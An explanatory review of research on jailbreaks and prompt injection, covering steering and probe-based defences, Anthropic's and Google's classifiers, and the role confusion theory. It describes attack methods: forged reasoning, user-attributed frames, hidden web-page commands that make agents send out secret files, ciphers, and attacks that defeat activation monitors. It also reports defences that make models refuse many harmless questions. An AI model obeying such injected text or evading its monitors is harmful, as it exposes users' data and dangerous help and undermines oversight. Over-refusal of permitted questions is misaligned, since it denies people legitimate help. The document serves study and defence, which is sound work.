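Two defences from 2026 take the problem of unseen attacks more literally, and use no jailbreak prompts in training at all.

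Earlier defences that steer activations towards refusal learn from a fixed set of known jailbreaks and often fail on others. *Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead simulates the effect of a jailbreak inside the model. The researchers first find, without labelled examples, directions that strongly change the model's behaviour when its activations are shifted along them. They then shift the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, and some of the shifted activations resemble those of a successful jailbreak. They train a steering function to push these activations back towards refusal and leave harmless requests alone. After each round of training, they search for the simulated activations that the function handles worst and train on those.

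Yu and colleagues also imitated jailbreaks internally, but they assumed that jailbreaks erase one known direction, whereas the search here can find others. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the activations seen in real jailbreaks, and the defence improved. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six families of jailbreak.

An unofficial online summary, Papernotes' *Steering Beyond the Support*, lists the models as Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the attacks as GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz, PAIR, TAP (a relative of PAIR) and prompts padded with examples. It reports that the new method cut Mistral's average score for harmful answers from 59.7 to 5.3 out of 100. Circuit breakers cut it to 5.4, but they also made Mistral refuse 83% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. With the new method, the three models refused between 16% and 23%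 of such questions. Zou and colleagues had reported that circuit breakers caused almost no loss of ability, but standard tests of ability contain few questions of this kind.

According to a summary on Papernotes, attacks designed to get around the steering raised the harm score on Mistral from 7.1 to 15.5, compared with 63.3 for the undefended model. If those figures are right, the adapted attacks weakened the defence but didn't defeat it. Jailbreaks written in codes or ciphers, which none of the six families relies on, may produce activations that the simulation can't reach, according to the summary.

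*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a method for detecting jailbreaks instead of steering the model away from them. MTK stores the model's activations for 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful ones. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their closeness to a new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. The lowest possible average is 5.5, which occurs when harmless prompts fill the first ten places. An ordinary question should stay near 5.5 at every layer.

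A jailbreak should follow a different path because it contains a harmful request wrapped in something else. In the team's example, AutoDAN jailbreaks looked most harmful in layers 16 to 20 and moved closer to the harmless prompts after layer 22. MTK learns the paths that harmless prompts take and flags any unusual path.

In tests of ten attacks on each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, MTK had a mean AUC of 0.94 and a lowest AUC of 0.835. It beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model. On requests translated into Zulu, where several of the other detectors did poorly, its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.95.

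This is good evidence of generalisation to unseen attacks, although AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, was the source of both the jailbreaks and some of the stored harmful prompts. The overlap probably didn't matter much, because in a smaller test, replacing AdvBench with another collection raised the score in two of three comparisons.

The team then used full knowledge of how each detector works to attack MTK and four earlier detectors that also read a model's internal signals. The earlier detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks adapted to them. MTK caught 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. However, the adaptive attacks could only approximate what MTK measures, and Zhang and colleagues accept that someone may find a stronger attack.

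MTK's more immediate problem is false alarms. It caught 93% of gibberish-suffix attacks when set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. At that rate, a company that receives a million harmless prompts a day would block 50,000 of them. When set to flag only 0.1% of harmless prompts, MTK caught 19% of the attacks, and the two other detectors in that comparison caught 3% and 12%.

### Probes inside Gemini

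AI companies have to keep false alarms very rare, and they have settled on simpler tools such as probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings guided the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

Ordinary probes had trouble with long prompts. A common design averages the scores of all tokens, so one harmful sentence barely changes the average when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The team's new probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts and conversations, then compared it with an averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a filter.

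| Test | New probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
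| Requests rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The new probe was not trained on long prompts, published jailbreaks or stories. It did very well on two of these and badly on the third, so a good result on one set of unseen attacks doesn't reliably predict the result on another. It also missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several messages, which were in its training data. Understanding helped most clearly with long prompts, because the team knew why averaging failed and could fix it without training on long examples. But this was an understanding of the probe, and the fix didn't require a theory of how jailbreaks affect Gemini.

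Running the probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors overall than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each of the paper's stories in a single attempt, without revising it in response to the probe, although the paper calls the stories "adaptive red teaming". Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (ICLR 2026), attackers who optimised against some activation monitors cut detection from 100% to 0%, though some probe designs were more resistant.

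### Probes inside Claude

Anthropic has published the most extensive human test of a defence that includes a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor used one filter on the user's prompt and another on the model's answer. Red teamers got past these filters by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt.

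Anthropic found that its second filter was failing because it checked answers without the question, so the company switched to a single filter that checks both together. This explanation helped to block a whole group of attacks, but it came from red teaming and was about how the filters were arranged, not the model's internal mechanisms.

The company added the probe later, mainly to save money. It monitors activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If its score is high enough, a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

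final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × filter

The combination works well because the probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes. Two filters that both read text shared more of their mistakes, and combining them helped less. This matches Nanda's prediction that interpretability would be useful as one of several imperfect defences. But the probe learned from labelled examples, just as the filter did, so its success supports using a model's activations but is little evidence that anyone can explain them.

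In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. The company also paid people to try to break each version by finding a single method that would get it to answer eight weapons-related questions. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

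| System | Attempts | Serious attacks | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100 |
| One filter for both | 226,000 | 2 | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 |

These attackers were adaptive, since they could see the system's responses and had about 1,700 hours to work on the final version. They found only one serious attack in that time, which is a strong result but weaker evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. At the rate for the version with two filters in sequence, they would have found about two serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, and the difference between one and two could easily be luck. The saving in compute is much clearer.

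Attackers who get through may also get worse answers. When Anthropic applied two of the disguises from its earlier red teaming to a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The company didn't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggests that a better disguise could do less damage to the answers.

No paid tester found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Paid testers had found no such method for the version with two filters either, but experts outside the bounty programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

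## Prompt injection: what the role confusion theory predicted

Most of the internal explanations described so far are about refusal, so they don't account for prompt injections that contain nothing a model would refuse. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's ICML paper *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) proposed the role confusion theory to explain such attacks. The theory is that a model infers who wrote a text mainly from its style, and only weakly from the label that marks its source. Attackers can easily imitate the style, even though they can't forge the label.

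The theory can be tested because it identifies a specific weakness, includes a way to measure it inside the model, and predicts that some versions of the same injection will work much better than others.

### Role labels

A model receives a conversation as one continuous text, so the company's software adds special markers that divide it into sections and give each section a role. There are usually five roles: system (the developer's standing instructions), user, reasoning (the private working that a model writes before it answers), assistant (the answer the user sees) and tool (anything fetched from outside, such as a web page). Users can't normally type the markers, because the software removes them or breaks them up.

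Developers intend each role to carry a certain amount of authority. System text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool text as information, never as instructions. Reasoning is a special case because a model has to trust its own. Reasoning would be pointless if the model had to justify every conclusion again before acting on it.

The labels began as a formatting trick, according to *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a June 2026 write-up by the same team. Around 2020, a model given a simple sum might continue with another sum instead of answering. People therefore put a speaker's name before each line, as in the script of a play, so that the natural continuation was an answer. With ChatGPT in 2022, these names became markers that users couldn't alter. Developers added the tool and reasoning roles later, as they needed them. Agents now depend on the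 labels for security, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

Suppose the bookshop's assistant reads a supplier's web page that contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. The assistant could resist by noticing that the instruction came from a web page and therefore has no authority, or by recognising a request for customer data as a familiar kind of attack. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorisation, a distinction they borrow from the 2025 paper *The Illusion of Role Separation*.

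An assistant that perceives roles should resist an injection however the attacker words it, while one that has memorised attacks should fail when the wording is unfamiliar. Both should do well on a benchmark of familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly memorise, which would explain why the human attackers recruited by Nasr and colleagues beat models that had scored almost perfectly on benchmarks.

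### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues trained their probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text, putting each passage under each of the five labels. The words are identical in all five versions, so the probe can learn only how the label changes the activations. A probe trained on ordinary conversations would be useless for testing this theory, because user messages also tend to look like questions, and the probe could learn to detect that instead of the user label.

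The probe has one set of weights for each role. For a token with activations h, the probability that it belongs to role r is

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

where training sets the weights w and the constants b, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probability for the reasoning role can serve as a "reasoning score" and the probability for the user role as a "user score". The team accepted a probe only if it also identified roles correctly in real conversations, which it had never seen in training.

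They first tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the average reasoning score was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. They then removed all the labels, and the model's reasoning still scored 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

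This result is strange because the probe learned only the effects of labels. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "written like reasoning" in the same way, and that style has the stronger effect when label and style conflict.

One chat about tomatoes is weak evidence, so they repeated the test with 200 conversations on four open models. This time they labelled users' messages as tool output, the mismatch that occurs in an ordinary prompt injection.

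| Model | User score with the user label | User score with the tool label | Tool score with the tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The labels lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If they worked as developers intend, the user score would fall to almost zero under the tool label, and the tool score would be close to 100%.

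### Forged reasoning

If a model gives text authority because of its style, an attacker gains the most by imitating the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues call this attack CoT Forgery ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for reasoning). The attacker has a second language model write fake reasoning that concludes the request is allowed, then adds it to a message or a web page. The attack needs no access to the target model's weights, and the team made only one attempt per request.

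They tested it with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the success rate was over 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% on three versions of GPT-5. The average across the six was about 60%. The attack also worked between 74% and 92% of the time on models from three other companies.

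Agents were vulnerable too. The team hid a command in 100 web pages telling agents to send out a secret file. The command alone worked no more than 2% of the time on most models, but 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. With forged reasoning added, it worked between 56% and 70% of the time on every model.

The team ran two further tests to find out why the attack works, since a high success rate doesn't show this. If a model mistakes the forgery for a conclusion it has already reached, it shouldn't examine the argument. To check this, they replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's clothes. The absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones.

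In the other test, they had a language model reword each forgery to keep the argument but remove the style. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the average reasoning score of the forged text fell from 79% to 29%. The original forgeries had scored higher than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%, probably because they exaggerated its style. Smaller edits also reduced the success rate on gpt-oss-20b, but by less. Replacing a single characteristic phrase cut it to 42%, and turning the clipped grammar into ordinary prose cut it to 26%.

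These results would be hard to explain if the forgeries worked by persuasion, because rewording them didn't change the argument, and the argument's quality hardly mattered.

Ye and colleagues then pooled the original and reworded forgeries, 626 attempts in all, and sorted them by reasoning score. Attempts in the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest-scoring group 90%. The probe measures the score before the model has written anything, so it can forecast whether a particular attempt will work. But the pool combined two kinds of text that were already known to succeed at very different rates, so any measure that could tell them apart would have shown a steep rise in the success rate.

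### Declared roles and ordinary injections

Most prompt injections imitate a user, and users don't share one style that a researcher could add or remove. Ye and colleagues therefore kept the malicious command the same and wrote 212 frames of text to put around it. Some frames stated who had written the command, others copied the layout of various chat formats (a trick attackers already used), and others gave no hint of a role. The team measured the user score of the command alone.

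Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all frames, but 100% of those in the top 5% by user score. Claiming that a command came from the user therefore moved the model's activations in the same direction as the real user label. In 1,000 attempts against an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

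Perhaps frames that name the user are just better attacks, and the user score adds nothing. The team checked this with a regression:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84A − 0.64T

where U is the user score from 0 to 1, A is 1 if the frame attributes the command to the user, and T is 1 if it attributes the command to a tool. Under this formula, if two frames both name the user and have user scores of 0.2 and 0.5, the first should succeed 47% of the time and the second 84%. The score therefore carries information that the wording of the claim does not.

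This is the paper's best evidence for the role confusion theory because the command never changed and the injections were ordinary. The team had designed the forged reasoning, by contrast, to demonstrate the theory.

The theory also accounts for why system prompts lose influence as they get longer, a weakness that doesn't involve an attacker. On gpt-oss-20b, text at the start of a conversation scored close to 100% as system text even without a label, while a correctly labelled system prompt placed 100 tokens into the conversation scored 5%. The model seems to identify system prompts by their position. Across 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the ratio of the system score to the user score predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on the number of tokens.

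### The attack came before the paper

In their write-up, Ye and colleagues introduce forged reasoning as a test of the theory, but add that they developed it in late 2025 for an OpenAI red-teaming contest, which they won. They may have developed it slightly earlier, since MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a research centre in Munich, reported another team's result in the contest on 27 August. The security company Giskard (2026) was offering a test for forged reasoning in its scanning software by 12 February 2026, before the paper went online in March.

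The theory may still have guided the attack. Nils Durner, who also presented work at the contest's closing workshop, writes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the winning entry already included a classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier showed that the model registered the injected text as its own reasoning. So the attack and an early form of the measurement appeared together, and the public record doesn't show which idea came first.

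Other people found similar attacks without the theory. Ye and colleagues cite H-CoT, an attack from February 2025 that hijacked the safety reasoning of several leading models. *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails* (2025), which won an honourable mention in the same contest, attacked the reasoning of OpenAI's open models by tampering with the structure of the conversation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago found imitation reasoning by trial and error while red teaming gpt-oss-20b. Forged reasoning therefore doesn't count as a new class of attack that the theory predicted.

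The role confusion theory also does not cover every attack that uses reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) padded harmful requests with long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving and succeeded at least 94% of the time on four leading models. They attribute the attack's success to a mechanism other than role confusion.

The theory did predict how known kinds of attack would behave when modified. It implied that absurd arguments would work about as well as sensible ones, that rewording would ruin a forgery, and that the user score would show which frames made an ordinary injection succeed. All three predictions were correct, and a theory based on persuasion would have got at least the first two wrong. But these predictions, like those of Wei and colleagues, appeared in the same paper as the tests that confirmed them.

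In the write-up, Ye and colleagues also forecast that if the boundaries between roles are soft, text that gives no commands could still influence an agent. For example, an enthusiastic product page might make a shopping agent more enthusiastic and more likely to recommend the product. They expect companies to exploit this legally and on a large scale.

The forecast specifies a weakness and a setting, but not which models should be vulnerable or how large the effect should be. In early tests, the team could change how trusting or sceptical an agent was, but some material that would put people off a purchase did not deter the agent. If this kind of manipulation becomes common, that will be some evidence for the theory, although someone familiar with advertising might have made the same prediction without it.

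### Cause or symptom?

Owain Mogford, a professional red teamer, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and found results in the same direction as the originals. He then asked whether the model acts on what the reasoning score measures, or whether the score only predicts the model's behavior, so that changing it would not change what the model does.

Mogford pushed the activations along the probe's reasoning direction for 16 harmful questions, without changing the text. The attacks succeeded about as often as before. At the same reasoning score of about 93%, the reworded forgeries succeeded only 25% of the time, while the originals succeeded 75% of the time. This looked like good evidence that the probe measures something that accompanies successful attacks but doesn't cause them to succeed.

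But Mogford also tried a direction computed from the difference between successful and refused attempts, which should change the outcome if any direction could. It had little effect, so the method was too weak to support either conclusion. A stronger method, copying activations from a run with a reworded forgery into a run with the original, reduced the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much.

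Mogford gives two reasons to suspect that what the probe measures accompanies successful attacks but doesn't cause them. First, about 95% of the difference in activations between the original and reworded forgeries lay outside the directions that the probe reads. Second, among forgeries written in the same style, the score no longer predicted which would succeed, which fits the suspicion that the rise from 9% to 90% came mostly from mixing two kinds of text.

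Charles Ye (charlescye) replied in the comments and accepted much of this. He said the team's own steering attempts had looked promising but weren't robust, and he agreed that the probe detects a consequence of the model's role signal rather than the signal itself. Ye said the paper's claim is that role confusion causes injections to succeed, whichever direction in the model's activations carries it.

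Ye defends that claim with a method economists use when they can't control a suspected cause directly. They look for something that shifts the cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. In the experiment with 212 frames, the frame serves this purpose because it changes the role the model assigns to the command but not the command itself. Ye concedes that the experiments with forged reasoning are messier, because rewording changes many things at once.

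The argument depends on the frame having no other effect, which is hard to guarantee. A frame that copies a chat format might also make the command stand out from the page, or suggest that the page has ended. Ye replies that any alternative signal would have to respond to both real labels and false claims, and also influence whether the model obeys, and that anything that does all three is the role signal or part of it. This reply is convincing for frames that only name an author, but less convincing for frames that imitate a layout.

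*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) offers some independent evidence that such signals can affect what a model does. The study looked for an internal marker of a model's own messages in 25 models, and twelve lacked one. In models that had it, adding the marker to a user's message made the model claim that message as its own. A model could claim a message without obeying it, so someone would still have to make a similar edit to an injected command to settle whether such signals make a model obey it.

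### Newer models

The paper's measurements all come from four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the two sets of attempts sorted by score come from gpt-oss-20b alone. Larger models may behave differently. In their write-up, Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which would mean the models still judge by style.

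That may be right, but they give no success rates, and outsiders can't run role probes on closed models to check. Ye suspects that this kind of defence makes a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring, because a model that has learned to doubt its own reasoning may stop acting on it. The evidence for this is anecdotal so far.

The paper predicted that further training would teach models to catch forged reasoning without removing the underlying weakness. If so, new kinds of imitation should still work. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models, including GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as agents on a simulated network. Injections in the style of the target model's own reasoning succeeded up to 50% of the time, while injections with the same malicious goals in an ordinary user's voice never succeeded.

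The first result is what we would expect from the theory, and it comes from a separate team that used models released after the original attack. The second fits less well, because the theory implies that a command that sounds like a user should also gain authority. The models may have memorised that pattern, which the theory allows for. But if its supporters can attribute every failed injection to memorisation, no result could count against the theory unless they also measure the role scores.

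Models also differ in how much style affects their behavior. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) varied the style of conflicting system and user instructions on eight models. When the user's instruction was in the style of a jailbreak, two Llama models almost never followed the system prompt. Gemma-4-31B kept following it in every combination of styles, and gpt-oss-20b's compliance with it didn't collapse either. This result makes it less likely that all models share one structural flaw to the same degree, although writing in the style of a jailbreak isn't quite the same as imitating another role.

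### Defences

The clearest test of whether a model has learned to perceive roles or has only memorised attacks is to train it to resist one kind of imitation and then try another. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports this test for text that sounds like another role and text that contains fake role markers. After training on either kind, an existing model did very well on new examples of that kind but hardly any better than before on the other. A small model built for the study had resisted fake markers, but became vulnerable to them after it was trained against imitated style.

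This supports the theory's claim that training on attacks doesn't teach a model to perceive roles. But in practice role confusion behaves like at least two weaknesses, so a developer may not be able to fix it with a single repair.

Ye and colleagues suggest a detector that compares the role a probe reads with the role on the label and flags any mismatch. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt the role probes for a Qwen model and a Gemma model and tested a version of this detector by measuring how much untrusted text registered as system text. The AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The paper describes the test as exploratory, and a detector with these scores would raise far too many false alarms for a commercial product.

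Probes trained directly on examples of injections score better in tests. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), they have reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98, and Anthropic runs such probes on tool output in many of its products. But the standard test compares the moment just after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same conversation. These moments also differ in position, length and formatting, so a probe can score well without detecting the injection. Role probes avoid this problem because their training text is the same under every label.

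Before the theory appeared, several teams had tried adding a signal to each token inside the model to show which role it came from. An attacker can't write this signal, and role probes could now show whether a model uses it. But charlescye suspects that the habit of judging roles by style will be hard to remove, because models probably learn it from a huge amount of ordinary text before developers train them to use labels.

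## Jailbreaks and related failures: which were foreseen and which were not

The forged reasoning attack and the theory that explains it became public at the same time, so nobody can show that the theory came first. Most claims that an explanation predicted an attack have the same problem. The table gives dates for six weaknesses that researchers have explained in some detail.

| Weakness | Explanation published | Earliest published attack |
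|---|---|---|
| An object pasted into a picture changes the model's answer | March 2019 | 2017, with patterns found by software |
| A word written in a picture changes the model's answer | March 2021 | March 2021 |
| Certain tokens make a model malfunction | February 2023 | February 2023 |
| A request in code gets past a model's refusals | July 2023 | Before July 2023 |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt lead to more of them | April 2024 | July 2023, with only a few examples |
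| An answer that starts by agreeing tends to continue that way | July 2023 in outline, June 2024 in detail | July 2023 |

No explanation in the table is clearly older than the first attack in its row. But some explanations led their authors to a particular attack, and others led to forecasts about attacks that came years later.

### Image models in 2019 and 2021

The clearest examples of finding an attack by looking inside a model come from image recognition. In March 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a study of InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories such as "fireboat" and "snorkel". They ran a million photographs through the model, recorded the activations at one random spot in each, and arranged them on a map with similar activations close together. Then they divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations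 in each square, and used software to draw a picture that would produce that average. Animal heads appeared in one corner of the map and lettering in another.

They also drew maps that compared two similar categories. On the map for grey whales and great white sharks, the shark side included something that looked like a baseball. The model seemed to use the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the model classified it as a great white shark. With a larger baseball, it classified the photograph as a baseball.

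The team tried ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. The researchers also tried patches of random noise, to check that a patch wasn't working just by covering part of the picture.

Each forecast specified the object to paste in, the kind of photograph and the wrong answer. Carter and colleagues write that the maps revealed the patches "before we knew to look for them". But researchers had known since 2017 that a patch could fool an image model, and patches designed by software worked far more reliably. Many pairs of categories produced no patch, and the team suspected that another method would be better for finding patches systematically. Looking inside the model therefore led to new examples of a known class of attack, with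 a good explanation of why each one worked.

Two years later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) provided a stronger case in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with text, and found that some of its neurons responded to an idea in any form. One reacted to a photograph of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another reacted to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, so the team could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to the picture. In an example described by The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod.

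OpenAI named these typographic attacks, noted that they required only pen and paper, and believed that earlier systems did not have this weakness. According to the contributor notes in the paper by Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP was using text to classify pictures, Radford proposed attacks with written words, and Chelsea Voss then confirmed that they worked.

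This is the best case of prediction among the six. Radford noticed that CLIP could read text in images and worked out an attack that should follow from this, and a colleague tested it. This class of attack also seems to have been new. But Radford may have noticed this ability from CLIP's outputs rather than its neurons, in which case studying the model's internals contributed little to the prediction. The public also learned of the prediction and its confirmation on the same day.

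OpenAI released smaller versions of CLIP and was still deciding whether to release larger ones. The typographic attacks may not have been the main reason it held those back, since it was also worried about offensive associations it had found in the model.

### Tokens that a model had barely seen

In February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across a stranger failure in language models. Each token in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer. Rumbelow and Watkins were grouping the embeddings of older, open GPT models by similarity when they noticed some odd strings near the centre of the whole set. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username.

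They then asked OpenAI's closed models to repeat the strings. The models couldn't, and instead produced unrelated words, evasions or insults. This was probably because the strings were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the text used to train the models, so training had barely adjusted their embeddings.

The failure was not a jailbreak, because it didn't get a model to help with anything harmful. But Rumbelow and Watkins found inputs that broke closed models they could not inspect by studying open models with the same vocabulary, which is something forecasters would like to do more often. Their forecast was very narrow, a list of particular tokens. OpenAI seems to have acted quickly, since ChatGPT could repeat the tokens by the middle of the month.

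In this case, researchers observed the failure before they could explain it, but the explanation then helped them predict other examples. In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo used models' weights to identify tokens that had probably received too little training, then confirmed many of them by prompting the models. This worked partly because the failure had a simple cause, which was that the tokens appeared too rarely in training. By contrast, no one can yet list every kind of request that safety training missed.

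### Two explanations and thirty attacks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tried to explain jailbreaks in general as the result of two training failures, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. In July 2023, they reported tests of 30 attack methods, most of which they had designed from these two ideas. They labelled more than 5,000 answers by hand. The table shows how often some of the attacks worked on the 32 requests taken from the developers' red teaming.

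| Attack | Idea behind it | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | 3% | 0% |
| Asking for an answer that opens agreeably | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Forbidding the usual wording of a refusal | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Putting the request and answer in code | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 38% |
| The largest combination of methods | Both | 94% | 81% |
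| A popular role-play script from a website | Made by users | 75% | 0% |

On GPT-4, the script made by users beat every attack built from a single idea. The theory was most useful for choosing which ideas to combine. The combinations also worked on 317 further requests that the team hadn't looked at while designing them. The best individual method succeeded on 93% of those requests with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. The overall success rates, above 96%, are higher because they count a request as answered if any method worked.

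Claude's results also support the case against patching attacks one style at a time. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. Claude even refused a harmless request framed as role play. But each of the 32 harmful requests succeeded with at least one other method.

The team told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks before publishing them. They didn't claim to be the first to find either kind of attack, and they cited a social-media post about jailbreaking GPT-4 in Morse code. Almost two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two ideas a "prominent hypothesis" and tried to make them more precise by mapping which areas of language each stage of training covers.

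Their forecasts about later models are a better test. Wei and colleagues expected that making models larger would not by itself solve either problem, and that every new ability would give attackers something else to exploit. They gave a testable example. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but they thought GPT-5 might. They had already seen one case of this pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand requests in a common computer encoding, so an attack using that encoding failed, but the more capable GPT-4 understood the requests and sometimes complied.

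They also predicted that filters less capable than the model they guard would fail, because a filter can't detect harm in a message it can't decode. They called the remedy safety-capability parity, meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026) added less with its hypothesis about combined attacks, because Wei and colleagues had already shown that combinations were the most effective attacks and suggested that they might be the hardest to defend against.

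### Did anyone foresee the encrypted instructions?

In December 2025, Quanta Magazine described an attack that closely fits the forecast about filters. Researchers disguised forbidden requests with a simple substitution cipher. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok weren't powerful enough to decode the requests, so the requests got through, and the models decoded and answered them.

The July 2023 forecast predicted that encoded text would get past any filter less capable than the model it protected. The forecast would have been wrong if such filters had caught encoded requests. But people were already disguising sensitive words to get past safeguards in 2023, for example by splitting them into pieces. The forecast therefore correctly predicted that a known class of attack would keep working as models improved.

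The attack reported in August 2026 is harder to judge. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) describes the technique, Cryptographic Context Injection. It keeps malicious instructions encrypted until they are inside a trusted execution environment, which the system treats as safe, and decrypts them there.

Mismatched generalisation can explain this attack, but it can explain almost any unusual input the same way, so it is too broad to count as a forecast. The narrower forecast about filters comes closer to predicting the attack, because the instructions again pass a safeguard that can't read them.

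Even that forecast misses part of the weakness. Anyone who knows an encoding scheme can read the message, but reading an encrypted message also requires a key. A filter as capable as the model would still fail if it could see only the encrypted text, so it would also have to examine the instructions after decryption. The attack seems to depend at least as much on what the system trusts as on what its safety training covered, and Wei and colleagues did not discuss trusted environments.

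The 2025 proof by Ball, Gluch and colleagues about requests hidden in time-lock puzzles came closer in one respect. Like this attack, it uses cryptography to keep the filter from reading what eventually reaches the model, though it concerns computing time rather than trust.

Whatever credit the theories deserve, they didn't lead anyone to prevent the attack. According to Townsend, the researchers told xAI, which makes Grok, about it on 3 June 2026 and got no response. Google's disclosure programme doesn't cover jailbreaks. A company can hardly act on a forecast of an attack if it has no process for handling one that somebody has already demonstrated.

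### Many-shot jailbreaking

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next one. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI made it famous in 2020 with GPT-3. People could probably have guessed that a model would also learn bad behaviour from examples.

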